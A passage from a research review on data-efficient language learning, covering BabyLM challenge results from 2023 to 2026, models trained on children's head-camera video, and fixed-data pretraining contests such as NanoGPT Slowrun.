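In next-token prediction, the network's output at each position predicts the following token, whereas in masked prediction it normally predicts the token at that same position. GPT-BERT shifts the masked predictions back by one position, so each output predicts the following token under both objectives. A single network can then switch between objectives from one batch of text to the next. Training with one next-token batch for every seven masked batches gave good results across many tasks.

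On the organisers' four tests, GPT-BERT averaged 75.7 in Strict, against 64.8 for the best baseline, and 70.4 against 61.6 in Strict-Small. (The four baseline scores printed in the results table average slightly less, 64.0 and 60.8.) These gains look large because the baseline was weak. The organisers had trained their own LTG-BERT and had trouble keeping the training stable. Charpentier and Samuel's *GPT or BERT* (2024) puts the new model beside better-trained versions of the old ones:

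| Strict track | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | GLUE tasks | World knowledge (EWoK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' LTG-BERT baseline | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.4 | 51.9 |
| LTG-BERT as reported in *GPT or BERT* | 85.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 56.0 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 85.8 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 56.3 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 86.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT beat the previous winner by 0.3 points on BLiMP and 1.4 on average. Part of that gain may come from its training text, which was equal parts BabyLM corpus, FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value) and Cosmopedia (text written by a language model).

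Hu and colleagues tested whether the more successful of the 64 submitted models had simply used more computation. They fitted a regression that predicted each model's average score from the logarithm of its training FLOP, controlling for its track and type of network. More computation went with better scores, and the effect was statistically significant. The coefficient of 2.7 corresponds to roughly 3 to 6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, depending on the base of the logarithm. This correlation doesn't prove that computation caused the difference, since skilled groups may also train for longer. But the effect is similar in size to the gains associated with new methods. In a separate regression, a new training objective went with scores 4.5 points higher, new training text with 4.8 and a change to the network with 3.5. Building in assumptions from linguistics went with scores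 7.3 points lower, and curriculum learning with scores 3.6 points lower, though the curriculum learning result could be chance.

The 2024 round also had an image-text track. Children see what people are talking about, so pictures might let a model learn words from less text. The organisers offered 50 million words of plain text and 50 million words of captions for 2.9 million images. Only three teams took part, and none beat the baselines. The best entry averaged 52.6 on the vision tests, against 54.5 for the best baseline, and 61.3 on the text tests, against 65.2. Hu and colleagues suggest that models often rely on only the words or only the picture. A team publishing in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* later beat the earlier image-text baselines, but adding images still made models worse at purely linguistic tests. Still pictures with written captions are a poor imitation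 of what a child sees, and other researchers train on video from children's head cameras instead.

### 2025: a limit on rereading, and tests of human likeness

For the third round, the organisers limited how much text a model could process, counting repeats. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits as 100 million words in Strict-Small and 1 billion in the other tracks, or ten passes over a full-sized corpus. The winner of the 2023 Strict track had made over 450 passes.

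This limits only words, although they call it a limit on computation. As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, the rules don't restrict FLOP, so a team can still use a larger model or compute more on each word. In practice the amounts of computation are tiny. As a baseline, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT within the new limit, with 120 million parameters and about 1.6 billion tokens processed. By the usual rule of thumb that takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which Byrnes's gaming card could do in about four hours at its rated speed.

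The round also added tests of whether models resemble people. One compares the probability a model assigns to each word with how long people take to read it. Another uses copies of the model saved during training to check whether it learns words in the same order as children. Others use invented words. For example, people have preferences among "veeded", "ved" and "vode" as the past tense of "veed", and the score measures how closely the model's probabilities for these forms match those preferences.

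These tests had their own prizes:

| Track and measure | Winner | Winner's score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, language tasks | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict, human likeness | CLASS-IT | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small, language tasks | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Strict-Small, human likeness | MoEP | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Interaction, language tasks | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |
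| Interaction, human likeness | BLM | 20.8 | 20.4 |

Both Strict winners scored below the retrained 2024 winner, which was a baseline and so couldn't win. Charpentier and colleagues write in their ACL Anthology abstract that the Strict track beat earlier methods, but their results table contradicts this. In Strict-Small, AMLM-Hard-Decay gained one point by hiding the words that were hardest for the model to predict. MoEP, which divides its work among specialised sub-networks, had the round's only large gain, which came particularly from the test of word-learning order.

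The new Interaction track let a student model learn from a teacher, a larger language model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Entrants could not copy the teacher's weights or probabilities. The teacher could correct the student's writing, grade it or write new text for it, and any text the teacher wrote counted towards the 100 million words. The winning student, BLM, wrote endings for stories. Its teacher graded each ending for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning made BLM more likely to write endings that got high grades.

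The teacher helped very little. BLM beat the track's baseline, which also had a teacher, by less than half a point. On the language tasks, BLM scored below the 55.4 reached by an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the Strict corpus without a teacher.

Charpentier and colleagues found a positive correlation between training FLOP and score in the Interaction track, but no strong relationship in Strict or Strict-Small. They conclude that some methods do better for reasons other than the computation they use. That is probably true, but it doesn't overturn the 2024 finding. The new limit removed the main way of using extra computation, which was rereading the training data, and Strict had only seven submitted models. With so few models, all under the same limit, an effect could easily be missed.

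### 2026: three languages

The 2026 round has a multilingual track, in which one model learns English, Dutch and Chinese from a total of 100 million tokens. The text comes from BabyBabelLM, a collection for 45 languages by Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2026). For each language, they aimed to gather the equivalent of 100 million English words of material suitable for a child. The target size in bytes varies because languages need different numbers of bytes to express the same content.

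According to the BabyLM website, the limit of ten passes remains, but BabyLM no longer has separate image-text and Interaction tracks. Strict and Strict-Small entrants may now use images and teachers.

A findings paper for this round doesn't seem to be out yet. Earlier ones appeared with the workshop, and ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* announces this year's for the EMNLP conference in Budapest. For now the results come from entrants' own papers and their snapshots of the public leaderboard, so the standings may change:

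- *Qwenfant* (2026) describes the model that led the multilingual track when its makers submitted it, 11 points above the baseline. They had a large language model summarise the English corpus and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. They also used a larger network and made it read single characters in place of word pieces.
- The highest Strict score on world knowledge was 59.54%, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), whose own model achieved it. That model is larger than the baseline and its makers trained it differently, so the new form of attention may not deserve all the credit.
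- On 6 May, the best English BLiMP score in the Strict track was 80.75%, as *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) records. That was early in the round and below the 86.1% of 2024.
- *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) tests a Strict-Small model that passes text through the same layers several times. With 12 million parameters, it scored 71.2% on BLiMP, against 65.2% for a GPT-2 baseline ten times its size. Its overall score was lower, at 35.4 against 37.4.

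The looped model saves memory by doing more computation with each parameter. The ten-pass rule allows this because memory and computation don't count under the rules.

### The teacher problem

Qwenfant's training text was within the word limit, but a large language model trained on vastly more text wrote most of it. Summarising a corpus involves deciding what is important and how to phrase it clearly, and the large model learned to do both from its own training text. Qwenfant therefore indirectly receives some information from that text, even though the word count excludes it.

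The rules on helper models have loosened. In 2023, a helper model had to learn from the BabyLM corpus alone, although Warstadt and colleagues describe one submission that used a large language model to turn unrelated sentences from the corpus into coherent paragraphs. In 2024, entrants could bring their own text, and several used GPT-4 to write it. One team asked it for stories in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, and another asked for paraphrases, because parents often repeat a sentence to a child in slightly different words. In 2025, teacher models had their own track, and in 2026 they are allowed in the main tracks.

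How much information a teacher passes on depends on the form of its output. A grade for a finished story carries only a few bits, which may be why BLM gained so little. A hundred million words of carefully chosen text could carry far more. Qwenfant's 11 points alone don't show how much the rewriting contributed, because they also include the effects of the larger network and the change to characters.

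A parent who rephrases a sentence for a child is doing something like what GPT-4 did, but the parent learned to speak from a human quantity of words, as the grandparents did, and not from trillions of tokens. A BabyLM student with a large teacher may be a good model of how children benefit from conversation, and the method could make small models cheaper to train. But it is not evidence that anyone can build a capable system without a large corpus, because the teacher was trained on one.

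### Knowledge, pragmatics and reasoning

GPT-BERT scored 86.1% on BLiMP, about 94% of the way from guessing to human performance. The organisers argue that such scores reflect real grammatical generalisations, because linguists designed minimal pairs to reveal them. This is reasonable, but holding a conversation takes much more than knowing which sentences are grammatical.

The models do much worse on world knowledge. The EWoK test (Elements of World Knowledge) also compares the probabilities of sentences, but it tests facts and common sense. In an invented example, after "The ball is under the box", a model should assign a higher probability to "The box is above the ball" than to "The box is below the ball". Guessing scores 50%. In 2024 most entries scored close to that, and the best, GPT-BERT, scored 58.4%. Several teams first reported 60 to 70%, but Hu and colleagues traced this to a fault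 in the scoring software, which always chose the same option when a model gave both the same probability.

The training text may lack the relevant facts. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) compared small French and English models and found that speech to children helped with grammar, while Wikipedia consistently helped with tasks about meaning. BabyLM's organisers removed ordinary Wikipedia from their corpus in 2024 to make it more childlike. A child who hears little about boxes and balls can still learn about them through play, but a text-only model can learn about them only from text. Hu and colleagues also say that current networks may learn grammar more readily than relationships between concepts.

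Pragmatics is the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. It depends on conventions that the philosopher Paul Grice called maxims, such as being relevant and saying as much as is needed. Askari and colleagues, who won one of the 2025 workshop's paper awards, tested whether small models can detect when a speaker breaks these maxims. The models improved with scale, but those trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

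Scores on reasoning tests are equally low, at least in Strict-Small. In entity tracking, a text describes things moving in and out of numbered boxes, and the model has to pick the correct contents from five options, so guessing would score 20%. On the 2026 leaderboard, the GPT-2 baseline scored 19.1% and the looped model 15.8%. COMPS tests whether a model can infer that an unfamiliar kind of thing shares the properties of its category. The same two models scored 51.8% and 51.0%, where guessing would score 50%. Both scored about 35% on Global PIQA, a hidden test of everyday physical reasoning that the organisers added shortly before the deadline. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists it among this year's tasks.

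BabyLM models also cannot pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, an ability that makes large language models flexible. When Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace fine-tuning with prompting in 2025, the models had not learned to do this. They cite earlier research in which the circuits behind the ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, while their own GPT-BERT baseline processed 1.6 billion. If that threshold holds for other methods, the contest's limits rule out an important part of general capability.

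### How far the best score has moved

No single score covers all four rounds, because the organisers keep changing the tests and how they weight them. Where tests stayed the same, the gains are small. From 2023 to 2024, the best Strict model went from 85.8 to 86.1% on BLiMP and from 78.3 to 81.5% on the GLUE tasks. In 2025, no winner in that track beat the retrained 2024 model. World knowledge scores have risen from 56.3% to 58.4% and now 59.5%, although the last figure comes from a different version of the evaluation.

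The big improvement came in the first round, when ELC-BERT beat the best baseline by 14 points in Strict and 16 in Strict-Small. Most of that gain came from a well-tuned transformer and many passes over the training text. BLiMP scores have little room left to improve, but scores on the knowledge and reasoning tests have plenty and have hardly risen in four years of entries.

Every winner so far appears to use a transformer language model. Simple Diffusion is a masked language model with a different training procedure, although diffusion is best known as a method for generating images. MoEP changes how the network divides its computation. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest with 18 teams, in which a small DeBERTa, also a transformer, won the prize for language understanding.

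The entry that differed most from the transformers was HGRN, a modern recurrent network. Recurrent networks predate transformers and read text one token at a time. In 2024 HGRN performed about as well as many of the transformers. Hu and colleagues found that the type of network had no statistically significant effect on performance, though 64 models were too few to rule out a modest effect. A type of network that learned far more from the same text should have stood out even among so few models, and none did.

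## Learning from video recorded by children's head cameras

BabyLM's captioned pictures didn't help models learn language, and blind people's normal intelligence suggests that sight isn't essential. Video from head cameras worn by young children allows a more realistic test of whether seeing what people talk about reduces the number of words a learner needs.

Models can learn the names of some common objects from one child's recordings, and a 2026 model learned from them to judge motion and depth. But networks that learn to recognise objects from this video do much worse than the same networks trained on curated photographs. None of the studies below shows that training on such video reduces the amount of text a language model needs.

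### The recordings

Most of this research uses two collections. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes one of them, recorded by three children in the United States and Australia who wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It contains about 500 hours of recordings, including 221 from a boy called Sam. All three mothers were psychologists, and none of the children had siblings at the time.

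*The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer and much larger collection, with 868 hours of video from 31 families with children between 5 months and 3 years old. The camera has a tall field of view, so an adult's face and the object in a child's hands can appear in the same picture. It also records how the child's head moves. Parents decide when to record, and some activities, such as bath time, are missing.

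The recordings cover only a small share of even the most-recorded children's waking hours. Assuming ten waking hours a day, Sam's 221 hours are about 3% of his waking time during the two years over which his parents recorded him. One BabyView child has 132 hours, or about 2% of 21 months. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that a child's visual experience up to age two and a half is a hundred times the size of their dataset, but that seems too high. At ten hours a day, it would be about 9,000 hours, or 18 times the size of the dataset.

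### Learning words from one child's video

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of Sam's video, about 1% of his waking time. It paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. Its model, CVCL, has one network that turns a frame into a vector, or list of numbers, and another that turns an utterance into a vector of the same length. The vision network had already been trained on Sam's video without any words.

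Training makes the vectors of a frame and an utterance more alike if they come from the same moment, and less alike if they don't. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

where $v_i$ is the vector for frame $i$, $u_i$ is the vector for the utterance that goes with it, and $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. Suppose there are two pairs, and the exponent is 2 for the right utterance and 0 for the wrong one. The model then gives the right utterance a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. A matching term works in the other direction, from utterances to frames. The model has no built-in knowledge of what words mean, so it can only learn that "ball" tends to occur when round things are in view.

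The test resembles one that psychologists use with infants. The model gets a word and four pictures and picks the picture whose vector is most similar to the word's. Vong and colleagues used frames from Sam's own video for 22 categories, and clean photographs of single objects for another 64. They compared CVCL with CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

| | Frames from Sam's video | Objects on white backgrounds |
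|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| CVCL, with utterances shuffled during training | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| CVCL's type of vision network, with a classifier trained on labelled pictures | 81.6% | 90.7% |

CVCL came within about 5 points of CLIP on Sam's surroundings but fell 65 points behind on the clean photographs. The first comparison favors CVCL because it was trained on video from the same home and some test frames contain more than one of the categories. On the photographs, CVCL scored above 50% for only 16 of the 64 objects, although its vocabulary included all their names.

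The bottom row suggests that CVCL's main problem was connecting objects with their names, rather than telling them apart visually. With labelled examples, a simple classifier could distinguish most of the objects using what the network had learned from Sam's video. Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled example is at least as useful as seven examples from natural speech.

Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that today's models can generalise meaningfully from less input than they get. That is true for familiar objects in a familiar home, but CLIP's 99.4% shows that the extra input improves accuracy. No child took these tests, but Vong and colleagues note that children between 18 and 24 months understand about 300 words on average.

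The basic finding has held up. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) used speech-recognition software to transcribe all three SAYCam children's recordings and trained separate models on each child's data. For every child, a model learned some word meanings, which carried over to the other children's videos. Changing the language network or the training objective made only a modest difference.

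Speech and sight are also badly synchronised. A parent may name a toy before it comes into view, or while it lies among ten others. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that picks out candidate objects and follows them for a short period around each utterance. It beat CVCL by 2.6 points on a 15-category version of the test with Sam's frames, a small gain given how much structure the model adds.

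The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that the usual training is too unlike childhood to show anything about how children learn. Most models train on shuffled video many times, whereas a child lives through each day once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses this objection with a model that learned words from a single pass through the video in its original order.

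Newer models have been tested on more than matching words with pictures. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) introduces a model trained on SAYCam, along with tests adapted from a standard assessment of young children. The model scored 55.2% on average, compared with 93.0% for human participants. On similar tests made from adults' head-camera video, it scored 41.1%, where guessing would score 31.8%. It roughly matched open models of its size, which probably had far more training data but hadn't trained on the test tasks. One version also learned from descriptions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it has the same teacher problem as BabyLM. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) continues this work with BabyView, using one reference model that matches pictures to words and another that generates text.

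### Learning to recognise objects

Emin Orhan and Lake asked whether a network could learn to see from a child's video without any words. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used SAYCam for this soon after the dataset was collected. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), they trained generic networks on each child's video separately, with no labels and no built-in knowledge of objects. They concluded that networks can learn broadly useful visual abilities this way. This is evidence that a learner can start without strong priors about objects, but it doesn't show that the networks see as well as children.

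Long and colleagues measured how far such networks fall short. They trained DINOv2 on several collections. DINOv2 learns without labels by comparing different views of the same image. They then froze the network and fitted a simple classifier to name the objects in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They also tested depth estimation and segmentation (dividing a picture into labelled regions).

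| Training images | Objects named correctly | Depth error (lower is better) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large curated collection | 84.5% | 0.307 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 77.6% | 0.456 | 34.7 |
| Adults' head cameras (Ego4D) | 54.4% | 0.525 | 23.8 |
| SAYCam, 476 hours | 52.5% | 0.518 | 21.1 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 1,344 hours | 53.3% | 0.505 | 22.8 |

ImageNet has about 1.4 million photographs, while Long and colleagues took about 8 million frames from SAYCam, so the number of pictures doesn't explain the gap. Variety probably matters more. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, found that BabyView children mostly see a few kinds of object, often from unusual angles. Adults' head-camera video gave similarly poor results, so the problem isn't specific to children.

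Training on more hours of video hardly improves accuracy. Long and colleagues trained models on between 1% and 100% of the data and fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of hours. If that trend held, DINOv2 would need more than 10 million hours of video, or over 2,700 years at ten waking hours a day, to match human accuracy at recognising objects.

This is an extrapolation across about four orders of magnitude, so the number means little. Orhan's earlier estimates, made with different methods, were one higher and one lower. But the data near the top of the range are no more encouraging. Going from 476 to 1,344 hours raised accuracy by 0.8 points. If that rate continued, the full 9,000 hours of a child's first two and a half years would add only another point or two.

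ImageNet is also an odd test of toddler-level learning, since toddlers can't name all of its categories either. Long and colleagues make this point and call for tests that both children and models can take. Parents in both projects have already filled in questionnaires about their children's vocabulary, which provide some of the material for such tests.

Language models did better on the same families' speech. Long and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 1.7 million words of BabyView transcripts, and it chose the grammatical sentence 63.5% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. With 24.5 million words of other speech to and around children, it scored 78.3%. They suspect that text is easier because transcription has already divided the sound into words, while video is unprocessed. If so, a child's visual experience may contain plenty of useful information that current methods can't extract.

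### A world model trained on BabyView

A different way of learning from the video has worked much better, at least for motion and depth. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network called BabyZWM to predict how a scene changes. Each training example is a pair of frames less than half a second apart. The network is given all of the first frame but only 10% of the second, about 102 of its 1,024 small squares, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like and the visible squares of the second show how things have moved, so the network learns to treat appearance and motion separately.

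The researchers then get answers from the trained network by changing its input slightly and comparing the predictions:

- To follow a point, they add a white dot to the first frame and see where the dot appears in the predicted second frame.
- To judge depth, they follow points between the left-eye and right-eye views of a scene. Nearer points shift further.
- To find an object's outline, they move one small piece of it and see what else moves along.

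None of these procedures uses labelled examples. The scores below are for the larger version, with 1 billion parameters.

| | BabyZWM, 868 hours of BabyView | Same network, about 7,000 hours of varied video | V-JEPA2, another video model, trained on BabyView | Best specialist system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point between two frames | 65.0% | 74.0% | 21.5% | 62.5% |
| Choosing the more distant of two points | 89.3% | 96.1% | 68.0% | 100% |
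| Outlining objects (overlap with the true outline) | 50.0% | 61.0% | 37.3% | 62.2% |

BabyZWM matched or beat several systems trained on human labels, though a specialist model with access to the whole video tracked points correctly 74.5% of the time. Training on the 132 hours of video from one child gave similar results on most tasks. So did a single pass through that child's video in order of age, with clips shuffled only within periods of up to a day.

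BabyZWM also did well on a new test of simple physics, in which a hand pushes or lifts objects. Its prediction was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture in 95% of cases. That standard is easy to meet, since a blurry prediction in roughly the right place would pass. The test leaves out object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist, because two frames are too few to test it.

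Part of BabyZWM's success comes from the hand-designed procedures used to get answers from it. When the researchers used a simpler method that matches similar-looking patches, its outlining score fell to 41.4%. DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, scored 48.4% with that method after training on the same video. With sharper images it scored 51.9%, slightly above BabyZWM's best score. BabyZWM clearly outperformed DINOv3 on the other tasks. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain, since the procedures are short enough to fit in a genome.

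The training method also mattered. When a smaller version was shown only 10% of both frames during training, its depth score fell from 94.2% to 71.8%, even with the same procedure for getting answers.

BabyZWM achieved this with little more than one pass through its data, the equivalent of about 950 hours of video, whereas the first BabyLM winner reread its data hundreds of times. By the usual rule of thumb, BabyZWM's training took about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 868 hours, although it does far more than predict the next half second of video. This is one of the few cases where a new method reduced the data needed without an obvious increase in computation, so it is more relevant to the search for a compute-efficient paradigm than most BabyLM entries.

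But Aw and colleagues have not yet compared BabyZWM with children. They used the specialist systems as a stand-in for people because few suitable human scores exist. The one human score they report, 84.5% on depth, came from people looking at a single picture, while BabyZWM had views from two eyes. BabyZWM also learns no words, so it can't be used to test whether seeing the world makes language easier to learn.

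### What passive video leaves out

A child chooses where to look and what to pick up, but a model trained on recordings cannot. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack action and embodiment. If children learn efficiently because they choose their own experiences, a model trained on their recordings may do badly because it has the wrong kind of data, even if its learning algorithm is good.

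The video still reflects some of the child's choices, because the camera turns with the head. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. It argues that infants' repeated views of the same few objects help them generalise from little data.

*Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) tested more directly whether gaze helps models learn. It used eye-tracking data from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers to crop video around the points where the toddlers looked, and compared this with versions based on adults' gaze, random gaze or no eye movements. The toddlers' own gaze supported learning about objects. Models trained on whole frames miss this benefit, but researchers can recover it wherever they have eye-tracking data.

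Touch is harder to replace. BabyZWM can predict what would happen if an object moved, and in 12 trial scenes it predicted that a heavy object would push a light one aside but not the reverse. A child can test such a prediction by pushing the object, but BabyZWM can't. Aw and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn which movements to try, and that they could compare its choices with the head and hand movements in BabyView.

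Lack of control over their input may therefore explain part of the gap between these models and children. It can't explain why DINOv2 learns so much more from ImageNet, because a network trained on still photographs doesn't control its input either.

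## Fixed data and unlimited computation: pretraining contests

BabyLM now limits how many times a model may train on the same text. Other researchers have removed nearly every limit except the one on text, to find out how much a model can learn from a fixed corpus with unlimited computation. The best method so far learns as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from about 1.3 billion, a data-efficiency multiplier of 12.9. By the estimate below, it uses roughly 700 times as much computation as the standard run it matches.

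### Why rereading and enlarging stop working

Kim and colleagues started with 200 million tokens of web text. They trained for more epochs and made the model larger, as developers usually do when data is limited. Both lowered the loss at first, but then it rose again. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even though they chose the best number of epochs and learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for each. The lowest loss they reached this way was about 3.75.

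Adding parameters or epochs can lead to overfitting because both make memorising easier. An earlier scaling law for repeated data predicts that loss keeps falling as epochs are added, but its fit excluded most of the runs that overfit.

Kim and colleagues' remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta g$$

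Here $w$ is a parameter, $g$ is the adjustment computed from the training text, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. A parameter stays large only if the training text repeatedly reinforces it, so the model keeps recurring patterns and loses one-off details. At a learning rate of 0.001, the usual setting of $\lambda = 0.1$ removes 0.01% of each parameter per step. The best setting was 0.8 for the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, and 3.2, over 30 times the usual value, for the two largest.

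With weight decay retuned, every increase in model size $N$ lowered the loss. The gap between the loss and its floor of 3.43 shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so doubling the model cut the gap by about half. In the Chinchilla law, doubling the model removes only about a fifth of the loss that comes from limited size.

### Why several models beat one large one

The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models falls in a similar way as members are added, but towards a lower limit of 3.34. Three members are enough to beat the 3.43 predicted for a single model of infinite size.

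Kim and colleagues take their explanation from a theoretical paper by Allen-Zhu and Li. Data often contains several partial clues to the right answer, such as the topic of a passage and the grammar of the sentence. A single network tends to learn one clue that works well enough, and a network with a different random start may learn another. Averaging their predictions uses both clues. This also fits the finding that the best ensemble members are slightly overfit. Training each member for more epochs with less weight decay makes it worse alone but lowers the ensemble's floor from 3.34 to 3.27. Letting the members grow to infinite size as well lowers the floor to 3.17.

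The multiplier of 5.17 comes from that last number, in four steps:

1. Find the best loss the standard recipe can reach with 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and fit a curve through the four results.
2. For each of four model sizes, train ensembles of up to five members on 200 million tokens, and extrapolate to infinitely many members.
3. Fit a curve through those four extrapolated losses and extrapolate again, to infinitely large members. This gives 3.17.
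4. Read off how much data the standard recipe would need to reach 3.17. The answer is about 1.03 billion tokens, or 5.17 times 200 million.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss, by extrapolation | Multiplier at that loss | Multiplier of the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 (measured) | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

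The fourth step is fairly safe, because 1.03 billion tokens is within the range that Kim and colleagues measured. The weak point is the third, which fits a curve to four points that are themselves extrapolations. The multiplier of 3.75 needs neither extrapolation, so it is the better guide to what the method has achieved. (It equals the standard recipe's loss only by coincidence.)

That result came from an ensemble of five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters. If each was trained for 16 passes over the data, as Kim and colleagues' rule for ensemble members implies, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The standard recipe would need 750 million tokens to match the result. That run would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with the settings that worked well for the recipe at 200 million tokens, which were 600 million parameters and 4 passes. On these assumptions, the ensemble needs 3.75 times less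 data but about 12 times as much computation.

### Getting the gain into a small model

Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a student one-eighth the ensemble's size, which they trained on a mixture of the corpus and text generated by the ensemble. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to run the model but increases the compute needed for training, which now includes training all eight members and generating the text. The extra compute is worthwhile for someone who plans to use the model heavily, since it is needed only once.

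Kim and colleagues got a stranger result when they used a single 300-million-parameter model to teach a student of the same size. The student did better than its teacher and roughly matched the 3.43 floor, although the generated text contained no information beyond what was in the corpus or the teacher. Several other groups have found that models get worse when they learn from their own output, which Kim and colleagues avoided by keeping the real text in the mixture. On Allen-Zhu and Li's account, the student finds some clues of its own because it starts from new random weights, and it also learns the teacher's clues, so it acts like an ensemble of two models.

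Models with lower loss also did better at answering questions. Kim and colleagues did not test on three question-answering benchmarks until they had chosen their recipes. On these benchmarks, their best ensemble beat the best model trained without strong weight decay by 9% on average.

### The mathematics result

Kim and colleagues' largest multiplier, 17.5, comes from a different kind of experiment, in which they continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a model Meta had already pretrained, on mathematical web text. They used 4 billion of the collection's 73 billion tokens.

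| Training | Average score on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, several epochs | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of two such models | 38.8% |
| Ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble of eight beat the model trained on all 73 billion tokens. But more than half of the improvement needed to catch up came before any ensembling, mostly from using smaller batches, which update the model more often. The 73-billion-token model didn't use smaller batches and would probably have scored higher with them, so the 17.5 figure partly reflects fixing a poor batch size, not only better data efficiency. The ensemble's lead also comes mostly from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. On MATH, which is harder,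 the scores were 23.5% and 23.4%.

The count also excludes all the text used in the models' earlier training. An ensemble of pretrained models learned a specialty from relatively little text, which is useful to developers but very different from learning mathematics from scratch. Kim and colleagues omit the 17.5 figure from the abstract and main text of their ICLR 2026 conference version.

### NanoGPT Slowrun

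In February 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* turned the same problem into an open contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, which is slightly less text than BabyLM's Strict track allows. The lowest validation loss wins. The main track has no time limit beyond a practical ceiling of one week on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. The name plays on speedruns, contests to reach a given loss in the shortest time. Q Labs argues that speedruns exclude methods that learn more from each token but take longer.

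Its opening entry closely followed Kim and colleagues, using a large model (2.7 billion parameters), a weight decay of 1.6, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Over the next three weeks, the multiplier Q Labs announced rose from 2.4 to 5.5 and then to 10.

The 2.4 multiplier seems to rest on a different standard from the later figures. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the current standard, a table of the losses that nanochat models reach with 100 million to 2 billion tokens. By that standard, the opening entry already has a multiplier of 3.9. The table below converts the main records the same way and gives the total chip time for each.

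| Date in 2026 | Loss | Multiplier | Main change | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 3.402 | 3.9 | One model of 2.7 billion parameters | 6 |
| 27 February | 3.264 | 5.2 | Eight such models, averaged | 54 |
| 7 March | 3.126 | 8.0 | Better network; longer training; each model also imitates the previous one | 128 |
| 19 March | 3.045 | 10.1 | Ten models; repeated layers | 704 |
| 31 March | 3.024 | 11.0 | Twenty models | 1,470 |
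| 23 April | 3.001 | 12.1 | More models; several refinements | 2,176 |
| June | 2.987 | 12.9 | q0, described below | not reported |

Small differences in loss produce large differences in the multiplier here, because the standard curve is nearly flat. A standard model's loss falls by only 0.08 when its data grows from 1 billion to 1.4 billion tokens.

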